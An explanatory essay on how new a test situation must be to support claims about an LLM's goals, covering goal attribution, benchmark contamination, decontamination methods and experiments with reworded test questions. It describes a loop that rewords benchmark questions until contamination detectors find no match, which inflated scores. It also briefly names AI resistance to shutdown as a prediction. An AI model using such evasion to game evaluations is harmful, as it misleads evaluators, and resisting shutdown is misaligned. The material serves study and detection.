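# Surface, compositional and structural novelty in tests of large language models

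## Why a claim about a goal needs a new situation, and three ways to be new

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Researchers test such models by giving them questions, games or simulated jobs and recording the output. They usually want to know what the model will do in settings nobody has tried, so they draw conclusions that go beyond the test, such as that the model can do algebra or that it is trying to win. A goal attribution is a claim that a system pursues a stated goal, used to explain and predict what the system does.

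How much a test supports a claim about a goal depends on how the test differs from what came before it. A test can be new in its wording, in how it combines familiar parts, or in its underlying rules and payoffs. A model can handle one kind of novelty well and another badly.

### How models learn and how people test them

Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, which for today's models includes much of the public web, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. They may then train it on examples of the answers they want, or use reinforcement learning, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the dominant technique for training AI agents. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives each action a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward function is part of the training set-up,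 and the trained model may or may not acquire a similar goal of its own.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. They try to use questions held out of the training data, because a model that trained on a question and its answer can answer correctly by reciting. This is easy to check with a small training set but hard with a corpus the size of the web, and test questions do leak into such corpora, a problem known as contamination. Even a question that never appeared in training may differ from a thousand that did only in a detail such as a person's name, so holding a question out guarantees only that its exact wording is new.

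### Any behavior fits some goal

Finding a goal that fits a model's past behavior doesn't show that the model was pursuing it, because every possible record of behavior fits at least one goal. Decision theorists represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could go, and an agent with that goal acts to make the expected number as large as possible. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed how easily a system can meet this description, using a construction he credits to earlier writers.

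Take any policy, meaning a complete rule that gives an action for every possible history of events so far. Write π(h) for the action that the policy gives after history h. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

Over T steps, an agent that follows π collects T points, which is the maximum, and an agent that departs from π even once collects fewer. So π maximizes U, and this is true for any π. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Each is a perfect utility maximizer, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

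The construction is even easier when the evidence is a stretch of past behavior instead of a whole policy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that one can always choose a utility function that ranks what actually happened above every other history.

A similar problem arises in a more formal treatment. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) builds a mathematical framework in which an observer attributes a goal and an environment to a system as a pair. It proves that an agent is uniquely optimal for some such pair exactly when the agent is deterministic. A robot that twitches on a fixed schedule meets that condition, as does a chess program. The framework cannot yet rank one attribution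 above another, and the paper lists this as a crucial missing piece because Dennett thought the stance was far more useful for some systems than for others.

U therefore has no use, because someone who already knows π learns nothing from it, and someone who knows only the past behavior can't determine U's values for histories that haven't happened yet. There are as many ways to fill in those values as there are possible futures. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer from an agent's behavior the utility it is effectively maximizing. They face the same difficulty unless they restrict the candidate utilities beforehand.

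Some writers reject this objection. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* argues that the theorems connecting consistent choice with utility maximization concern utility over something specific, such as the final state of the world. A theorist who can assign reward at every step can make any policy optimal, but this method doesn't work if only the final state counts. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* maintains that these arguments still imply pressure on agents to have goals.

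Both replies may be right, but they leave a tester with about the same problem. Even if there is a pressure toward having some goal, an observer still doesn't know which goal a given system has. And the tester has to restrict utility to a specific thing anyway, by naming the goal before looking for it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) works this way when the utility function is known. It scores a policy relative to that function (in one example, +1 for reaching a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise), and the score is meant to capture how unlikely it is that the policy performed as it did by accident.

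### Two tic-tac-toe players

Shah answers this in a companion essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), where he argues that attributing a goal to a system is useful because it predicts what the system will do in circumstances that haven't come up yet. He illustrates this with two tic-tac-toe players.

One of them takes the rules as input and runs the minimax algorithm. It looks ahead through every legal move and every reply until the game ends, and works backward from there. Write u(s) for the result at a finished position s: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The value V(s) of any position is then

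- u(s), if the game is over;
- the largest value among the positions the player can move to, if it is the player's turn;
- the smallest value among the positions the opponent can move to, if it is the opponent's turn.

One player uses minimax to pick a move that leads to the highest value. The other is a lookup table that lists the move minimax would pick for every position of ordinary tic-tac-toe. In ordinary play, nobody could tell the two apart, however many games they watched.

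Suppose the win condition is reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Given the new rule, the minimax player flips the signs of u for finished rows, and the same calculation yields perfect play in the new game. The table still gives the old moves. When it has two in a row and an open third square, it takes the square and loses. When its opponent has two in a row, it blocks, taking a square that would have made the opponent lose. Shah expects the table to lose to anyone halfway competent.

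The minimax player uses its goal, u, to calculate every move, while the table only stores moves. Someone may have used u to make the table, by running minimax to fill it in, and a reader raised roughly this point in the comments under Shah's essay. But u is no longer used when the table plays. Something similar could be true of a language model whose developers rewarded it for winning.

Shah generalizes from the game. He wants to call a system goal-directed if there is a goal that lets us predict what the system will do in new circumstances, by working out which behavior best achieves that goal. The worry that an AI system would resist shutdown is a prediction of this kind, about the first time a person tries to switch it off. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also links goals to new situations, citing the idea that goal-directed models should adapt well to out-of-distribution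 settings, meaning settings that come from a different probability distribution than the training data. Shah thinks "human well-being" should count as a goal and "follow this particular policy" should not, but he admits that he has no theory that separates them.

Losing the reversed game also doesn't show that a player has no goal. A player could plan ahead, as minimax does, but always aim for three in a row, whatever the rules count as winning. It would lose the reversed game just as the table does, even though it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* allows for such cases, because its score treats a policy that reliably gets the worst result as no less goal-directed than one that reliably gets the best. (For people who dislike this, it suggests making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random play.) To tell the player that aims for rows from the table, a tester needs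 some other change, such as a four-by-four board, where that player would still make rows but the table has no entries.

### Surface, compositional and structural novelty

Surface novelty means new wording, names, language or format, with the parts and the underlying problem unchanged. Suppose the rules are written in Finnish, or the players write B and W instead of X and O. A minimax player still plays perfectly if it can parse the new description. If the table lists positions in the old notation, it has no match for the new ones, but it plays perfectly too once a translator converts them. So a test that changes only the surface mostly tests translation. Either player could pass, and a failure may mean only that the minimax player couldn't parse the rules.

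Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested language models on disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. One version swaps the markers and drops the game's name. In another, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers can be arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal sums to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the target becomes 30. The last is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

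Six models from the lower two of three capability tiers played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, and Rada and Lisý measured the share of the models' moves that a perfect player could have made. On the add-five version, GPT-5 nano fell from 88.0 percent to 78.5, and GPT-OSS 120B from 90.1 to 77.9. But GPT-5 mini rose from 92.2 to 97.1, and two others rose by a few points. No disguise lowered every model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the top tier, played perfectly in every version.

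That result could reflect reasoning, or the models could be translating the game into tic-tac-toe and recalling stored moves. Summaries of the models' reasoning often mention tic-tac-toe by name, and nearly all of Qwen 3.5's do on the sum-to-15 game. Rada and Lisý concede that a model may be using remembered positions once it has recognized the game. Their best counterexample is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named the game in only about a quarter of its add-five summaries and still chose a perfect move 99.1 percent of the time. This is suggestive evidence of reasoning, though a model can recognize a game without naming it.

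*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) removes surface cues more strictly. It gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic language and set tasks such as predicting the next state of the board. It then repeated the tasks with every freely chosen name replaced by a numbered placeholder, an unrelated dictionary word or a random string. A model that sees the word "rook" can guess from chess that the piece moves in straight lines, but if the name is a random string, it has to use the rules. With the original names, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the next state entirely right 95.6 percent of the time on average. These tasks test the rule-reading half of the minimax player, but not the other half, choosing moves in order to win.

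Compositional novelty means a new combination of familiar parts. For example, tic-tac-toe can be combined with Nim, in which players take objects from piles and whoever takes the last one wins. In the easiest version, the players finish one game, then play the other, and add up their points. Two lookup tables, with a rule for choosing between them, handle this perfectly, and so does minimax. In a harder version, a player either marks the board or takes from a pile on each turn, and the first to win either game wins the match. One player can now mark the board twice while the other takes from the piles. This can produce a board with two Xs and no O, which never occurs in ordinary tic-tac-toe, so the table has no entry for it. Minimax still works but has more positions to search. With starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, there are at most about 7.6 million joint positions, which a computer can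 search easily. Whether a new combination tests anything beyond the parts depends on whether the parts interact.

Structural novelty means a change in the rules, payoffs or causal relations that can change which action or method is right. In the earlier example of reversed tic-tac-toe, the minimax player adapts and the table fails. But such a change doesn't alter the right action in every position. The first player can safely open in the center in the reversed game, and a table for the ordinary game may well open there too, so its first move can be mistaken for understanding. A tester has to look at the moves where the two players would choose differently.

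### New to the tests, or new to the corpus

A situation can be new to the tests, meaning that nobody has yet observed the system in it, or new to the corpus, meaning that nothing equivalent appeared in the model's training text. This distinction matters a great deal for language models, but Shah's thought experiment doesn't need it because the table contains only ordinary tic-tac-toe.

Reversed tic-tac-toe is a known game. Online reference works list it as misère, avoidance, inverse or reverse tic-tac-toe, and they explain how the first player can avoid losing: take the center, then answer every move with the square directly opposite. A tester who has only seen a model play the ordinary game might switch to the reversed one and watch the model draw every time. Although the game was new to the tests, the model may have been following a strategy from its corpus, which would be like adding a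 second table to the first. A large enough table covers any fixed list of rule changes, so the reversal separates Shah's two players only if whoever filled in the table didn't foresee it, and people writing on the web have foreseen many such changes.

The same goes for the other kinds of novelty. Rada and Lisý assume that their disguises are unlikely to appear in pretraining data, but the sum-to-15 game is already known as Number Scrabble, and published descriptions of it include the magic square. The add-five version and the river story are more likely to be new. Combinations of games have been written about too. Notakto, for example, combines tic-tac-toe with Nim. Both players write X on one or more boards, and whoever completes the last remaining row loses.

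A question can also be absent from the corpus but already used repeatedly in tests. For example, a company might keep a set of questions off the web and run it on every model it builds.

Predicting a model's behavior in a situation that earlier tests did not include is a real test of a claim about its goal, because the prediction could fail. This is true even if the situation comes from an ancient game that the model may have seen in training. A successful prediction does not show whether the model worked out its moves or recalled them. The difference matters for the next prediction, because recall fails in situations the training corpus does not cover.

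### Mixed cases and borders

One test can be new in several ways at once. A version that tells the river story and adds that whoever makes the exact crossing drowns changes the wording and also reverses who wins. If a model then plays badly, the tester also has to run each change alone to tell whether the story or the reversal caused it.

Which kind of novelty a situation has depends on how one divides it into parts. Reversed tic-tac-toe is structurally new if the whole game counts as one part. If the parts are a board with lines and a convention about who wins, it is a combination of familiar parts, because many games, including Nim, have a version in which the usual winner loses. The match that mixes tic-tac-toe with Nim is a combination if the parts are games, but it also changes which move is right. A player who faces two in a row must block in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but in the match,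 if only one pile is left, the player can win at once by taking it.

So the tester has to list the parts, preferably before seeing any results, but the list may not match the parts a model learned in training. Adding 5 to every number in the sum-to-15 game doesn't change the game tree, so Rada and Lisý count it as a surface change. For a model that habitually looks for triples that make 15, however, it changes the rules, and the two models that did worse on that version may have had this habit.

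## Training on reworded test questions

A test question has only surface novelty for a model that trained on the same question in other words. To find out how much such training helps, researchers train an existing model further on a small set of reworded test questions (finetuning) and then test it on the originals.

### How developers filter out test questions

Before training, developers try to delete test questions from the training data, a step called decontamination. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined the two most common methods.

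The simpler method is string matching. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted any shared run of 13 words (a "13-gram") as contamination, and for GPT-4 any shared run of 50 characters. This is fast, but it misses reworded questions, because changing a word here and there breaks every long run. It can also match unrelated questions, such as two about group theory that both end with the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

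The other is embedding search. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Developers delete training items whose similarity to a test question is above some threshold. The trouble is choosing the threshold. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 could pick out reworded questions in abstract algebra but had difficulty with sociology. At 0.4, large numbers of unrelated algebra questions would count as matches.

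### Rewording until nothing matches

To make training data that passes such filters, Yang and colleagues ran a short loop on each test question:

1. Ask a strong language model, such as GPT-4, to reword the question without changing its meaning.
2. Compare the result with the original, using string matching or another detector.
3. If the detector finds a match, ask for a new wording. Stop when nothing matches, or drop the question after a set number of tries.

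One example comes from GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." In both, she eats three eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. A search for ten-word sequences that appear in both versions finds none.

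They then finetuned Meta's Llama 2 and its coding variant, CodeLlama, on the reworded questions and tested both on the originals. The versions below have 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. HumanEval is a benchmark in which a model completes short Python functions.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before (%) | Score after training on rewordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
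| GSM-8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then the strongest model available, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. The team's LMSYS blog post, *Catch me if you can!*, presents the result as a mock product launch for a 13B model that matches GPT-4 and shows no evidence of contamination under OpenAI's decontamination method.

Training on translations also raised scores, though by less for code. Training on a Chinese version of the MMLU questions raised Llama 2 13B's score to 80.9. Training on HumanEval solutions translated into the programming language C raised CodeLlama 13B's score from 36.0 to 48.2.

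These gains came from heavy repetition, since the models went through the reworded MMLU test set 16 times. Yang and colleagues also reworded the whole test set, which left no held-out questions for comparison. The scores therefore don't show whether the models only learned the answers to these questions or also got better at others of the same type.

As a remedy, they built an LLM decontaminator. For each test question, embedding search finds the few most similar training items, and a strong language model then decides whether each one is a rewording of the question. The search limits how many pairs the language model has to check, and the model's judgment replaces the similarity threshold. They tested detectors on MMLU pairs, half of them rewordings and half random. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are rewordings with the share of rewordings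 that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Matching on runs of ten words scored 0 on rewordings in all three subjects they tried, while the decontaminator scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the English rewordings.

Then they ran it on training sets that people were already using. CodeAlpaca, a set of coding examples written by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. A sample of StarCoder-Data contained 26, although its makers had removed files that contained HumanEval's solutions or descriptions. Even the training half of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, overlaps with its test half. One test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and a training question is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Nobody has to be cheating for this to happen. (Yang and colleagues leave open whether a training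 question that differs only in its numbers should count as well.)

### Same problem, different text

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for a wider class of overlaps and asked whether training on them helps with other questions. They worked mainly with Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's training data.

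They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if its wording differs but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This functional definition depends on what a model can learn from the item, not on how the item looks. The relation can hold in only one direction. For example, learning to sort a list of any length is enough to sort five numbers, but learning to sort five numbers isn't enough to sort a list of any length.

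Some of their duplicates are obvious. MBPP is a benchmark of Python exercises for beginners, and one exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere. The training data includes a C function that returns (4/3) times π times the cube of the radius. (In C the function is wrong, because dividing the integer 4 by the integer 3 gives 1, but the same formula works in Python.)

Other pairs take more thought to connect. Another MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the stretch of a list of integers with the largest sum. The exercises become the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a solver who knows only the list version still has to think of this conversion. Calling the list version "enough to solve the test item" therefore overstates how much it helps.

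The most common duplicates are pairs that share an algorithm but not a problem statement. They made up 63.2 percent of the duplicates found for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 42.9 percent of a sample for MBPP. Ordinary paraphrases in the same language made up 9.9 and 19.3 percent, respectively. Most of these duplicates therefore differ more from the test question than the duck-egg rewording does from its original.

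### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of the data used in Olmo 3's post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and 1 percent of its pretraining data. For each test item, they selected training texts with high cosine similarity to it and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to give each pair one of five labels: exact, equivalent, training task covers the test task, training task covers only part of the test task, or unrelated. Pairs with any of the first three labels count as duplicates.

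Using this method, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and about 76 percent of CodeForces items. The CodeForces duplicates were harder to find. When they checked only the closest training text for each problem, they found duplicates for 28 percent of the problems. When they checked the 100 closest, they found duplicates for 77.5 percent.

To measure the judge's errors, they labelled about 20 pairs of each type by hand and had the judge label each pair ten times. On CodeForces pairs where the training task covers the test task, 30.4 percent of the judge's labels missed the duplicate. Where the training task covers only part of the test task, 4.3 percent of the labels wrongly marked the pair as a duplicate. On MBPP, the judge missed the duplicate 16.5 percent of the time when the training task covered the test task, and wrongly reported one 4.5 percent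 of the time when the tasks were unrelated.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that they are undercounting. They are probably right about the number of duplicate pairs. But a test item counts as covered if the judge accepts even one candidate, so with dozens of candidates per item, a 4.5 percent error rate could produce many false hits. Such errors can't account for much of the 100 percent figure for MBPP, because the judge accepted the closest match for 90 percent of the items. The 76 percent figure for CodeForces may include test problems for which the training data contains only a strong hint, because a training problem could pass the final check on selected pairs by giving significant insight into a major part of the test problem, even if it wasn't enough to solve it.

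According to Spiesberger and colleagues, standard decontamination methods miss semantic duplicates. String matching would be expected to miss problems that share an algorithm but few words, yet it is nearly the only method developers describe. In the model reports they surveyed, the length of the word sequences that must match varies from 10 to 20 words, and only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions filtering by meaning, without saying how. A similarity threshold would work better, but still not well, since only 60 to 85 percent of the closest matches, those with similarity above 0.8, were duplicates.

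### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on duplicates of some benchmark questions also improves scores on the others. They finetuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of each benchmark (the "seen" half), then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark from a similar domain. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalization, meaning that the model has become better at this benchmark but not at the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

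They used three benchmarks:

- MuSR consists of long murder mysteries with two suspects. A program generates each story from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. To make a duplicate, Spiesberger and colleagues generated a new story from the same tree, or first changed branches that don't affect the answer.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who owns or drinks what. Duplicates had paraphrased text, shuffled clues, substituted categories (shapes for colors, say) or some mixture of these.
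- For MBPP, the duplicates were alternative Python solutions.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Similar items" are training texts with high cosine similarity to the benchmark that are not duplicates.

| Benchmark | Finetuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | new stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
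| | similar items | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | all three changes at once | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | similar items | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | alternative solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar items | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

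The clearest case is MuSR, where every type of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. Olmo 3 can't have been recalling answers to the unseen mysteries, because the finetuning data contained no version of them. It seems to have learned how to work through a mystery of this type. The training examples included step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In a shorter run, when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, the finetuned models scored about 82 percent instead of about 86. So part of what Olmo 3 learned was probably the method of the model that wrote the reasoning.

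Training on the similar items, which resemble the benchmark in topic and vocabulary, raised MuSR accuracy by 2.6 points at most, which is within the margin of error. This suggests that the larger gain from duplicates isn't just ordinary learning, in which a model that reads more detective stories gets better at detective stories. If the similar items had helped as much as the duplicates did, there would be no reason to single out duplicates, and filtering them out would leave the gain in place. The comparison isn't perfect, because the similar items came from Olmo 3's own training data. The model had already trained on them once, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

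On ZebraLogic, finetuning on semantic duplicates barely helped, and finetuning on puzzles with all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes took the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from the original format. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The model had therefore already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles, which inflated its score before finetuning.

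The MBPP results don't fit the pattern of shallow generalization either. Training on exact copies raised scores on the seen half but barely on the unseen half, which looks like memorization. Training on alternative solutions raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points, but each half has only about 210 problems, so a difference of that size could be chance. It also raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points. The alternative solutions came from Claude Opus 4.5 and had a comment above each line explaining what it did, so the training may simply have taught the model to program better.

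The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance. A model that can't solve these mysteries at all would show a flat score even if it had improved a little in general. So the large gain on unseen MuSR items is well supported, but the evidence that the gain is limited to MuSR is weaker.

### At the rate found in real data

Finetuning only on duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. Among the 0.1 percent of training texts most similar to an MBPP item, about 40 percent were duplicates of it, which is about 4 in every 10,000 training texts.

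They applied this rate to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries. For comparison they trained on the 10,000 ordinary examples alone (the clean run), and on a version with four exact copies of each seen mystery. They did this for three base models and averaged 20 answers per question. These are the percentages on the unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data:

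| Model | Before | Clean run | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

After training on semantic duplicates, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than in the clean runs, and all three differences are statistically significant. For the two Qwen models, made by Alibaba, training on exact copies had about the same effect on unseen mysteries, but it also raised scores on the seen ones to 99 or 100 percent, which would make a suspicious tester check further. With semantic duplicates, the Qwen models scored only 3 to 5 points higher on the seen mysteries than on the unseen ones, so a tester could not detect the training from the scores.

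The Olmo result is weaker than the final 11-point gap suggests. After five passes, the model trained on duplicates scored 56.5 on unseen items and the clean model scored 57.4. The gap appeared later, partly because the clean model's score fell to 51.0. The final score of the model trained on duplicates is 5 points above the clean model's score after five passes.

The "natural rate" is also somewhat doubtful. It comes from easy programming exercises, where duplicates are bound to be common, and there is no evidence that long murder mysteries have duplicates at anything like that rate. If 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate each MBPP item, then about a tenth of the training data would duplicate one of the benchmark's 257 test items, unless many examples duplicate several items. The experiment shows the effect of training on this proportion of duplicates, but it is still unknown how many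 benchmarks are duplicated at that rate in training data.

### Is it a problem if the tasks are in the training data?

A developer could accept all this and not see it as a problem. If people want help with a known range of tasks, one way to serve them is to train a model on many variants of every such task, and that model may be exactly what they need. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own project and call it valid.

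One reply is that developers who train on reworded test questions should say so, because they depart from the assumptions behind test scores. The theory of empirical risk minimization, which explains why a model that does well on its training examples should do well on new ones, assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Adding near-copies of the test to the training data breaks that independence. The other reply is that filling in between known examples, even perfectly, may not be the same in practice as coping with tasks unlike any of them.

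The objection is strong if the score is meant to predict how well a model will do routine coding next month. It is weaker if the score is meant to support a goal attribution, because a goal attribution is supposed to predict behavior in situations that nobody prepared for, and nobody can add those to training in advance.

### Studies that find less

Several other groups have trained models on leaked test questions, and they don't all find that the gains survive a change of wording.

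In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models (up to 344 million parameters) on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, as low as in models that had never trained on the test. These models had memorized the exact wording and numbers, so a reworded test fully exposed the contamination.

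In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and inserted test questions into the training data up to 256 times each. The models memorized these questions but mostly didn't get better at other questions from the same benchmark, and they got worse on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a word in a sentence refers to. Wei and colleagues also found that models pretrained on paraphrased MMLU questions failed to answer the originals, whereas Yang and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark.

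The accuracy gained from leaked questions can also fade with further training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions four times into the training data of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued pretraining for 13 percent of the remaining schedule, and 87 percent of that gain disappeared.

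The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the studies trained models on the questions at different stages. Yang and colleagues and Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned models that could already read and reason to some extent, and did no further training. The studies that found a smaller effect inserted the questions during pretraining, in models that were small or still learning the basics. Training on a reworded question can only help a model that can recognize it as the same problem as the original. LMSYS gives a similar explanation, that a 13B model is "smart enough" to see past the rewording. Timing also matters. Wei and colleagues found that models forgot questions inserted only in the first quarter of training and remembered best those inserted in the last quarter. Much of the contamination in Olmo 3 is in post-training data, which is used at the end of training. No study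 has yet varied model size, timing and wording together, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the effect should be stronger in today's leading models than in any model tested here.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) covers finetuning on exact copies of test questions rather than reworded ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.5 percent over six benchmarks after finetuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3 percent when the data included three copies of each benchmark. Finetuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average further, to 61.2 percent.

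### Why a reworded test can miss all this

Some testers reword a benchmark and check whether a model's score drops. This method detects memorization of the original strings, but not training on rewordings.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, built a test that makes the difference visible. They compare a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a reference set, which can be a reworded version, a set of newly written questions of the same type, or a different benchmark for the same task. Because the reference set may be harder or easier, they first fit a function H that converts a score on the reference set into the score that ordinary models with that result get on the original. The contamination is then

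δ = (score on the original) − H(score on the reference set).

In their example, a model scores 60 percent on the reference set. Models with that score usually get 37 percent on the original, but this one gets 72, so δ is 35 points.

They finetuned models on leaked benchmarks to validate the method. On GSM-8K, when they used reworded questions as the reference set, they missed exactly the models that had trained on rewordings or had gone through the leaked data only once. They then checked 20 well-known models and found no contamination using reworded questions, but four cases using newly written ones, with effects of 3 to 8 points. Mistral 7B's GSM-8K score, for example, was about 8 points higher than its score on new questions would predict.

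Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalyzed the same model outputs to measure what a comparison of scores on original and reworded questions misses. They measured each gap relative to the clean model before finetuning. Models finetuned on the original questions did 18.7 points better on the originals than on rewordings, so the comparison detected most of them. Models finetuned on rewordings did 9.1 points worse on the originals than on the rewordings, and the comparison detected none of them. But they did 33.4 points better on the rewordings than on newly written questions. Subtracting 9.1 from 33.4 shows that they did roughly 24 points better on the originals than on new questions.

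This differs from MuSR, where new mysteries were no harder for the finetuned model than the ones it had trained on. In the data that Xiao and Cheng used, most of the benefit was limited to the questions that the models had trained on in reworded form. The reasoning steps in the MuSR training data may explain the difference, since a model can learn a method as well as an answer from a worked solution. In both cases, though, the models answered the original questions far better after training, although they had never trained on the original text.

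A drop in performance on reworded questions is also hard to interpret. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording can raise models' performance as well as lower it. Memorizing the original questions would explain only the drops, so some apparent contamination may be sensitivity to phrasing.

Xiao and Cheng also found that 47 public models ranked in almost the same order on the original questions as on rewordings (a rank correlation of 0.997). With newly written questions, the correlation was still 0.972. Contamination seems to raise most models' scores by similar amounts. But their method, as they point out, can't detect a gain that all models share, so it supports the claim that one model is better than another, but not that either can do the task.

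A test question can be newly worded but pose a problem that is already in the training data. To establish that the problem is new, a tester has to compare it with the problems in that data, not just the sentences, in a search like the one Spiesberger and colleagues ran. They could run theirs because the makers of Olmo 3 published its training data. They warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. For most leading models, only the developer could do the same search, so an outside tester who rewords a question usually cannot find out whether the problem is new.

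## Small edits that keep or change the method needed

A tester who can't search a model's training data can still edit a test question and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. In a problem adapted from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Here are four small edits to this problem.

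| Edit | Example | Right answer | Does the old method work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Mei picks plums | 190 | Yes |
| New numbers | 37 on Friday, 65 on Saturday | 176 | Yes |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | Yes, if the solver ignores the clause |
| Changed condition | Sunday's kiwis make up half of the final total | 204 | No |

New names and irrelevant clauses are surface novelty, although the solver first has to decide that a clause is irrelevant. The changed condition is a small case of structural novelty, because it alters how the quantities depend on each other. The solver can no longer work out Sunday's number from Friday's alone, and has to notice that Friday and Saturday together make up the other half, so the total is 2 × 102.

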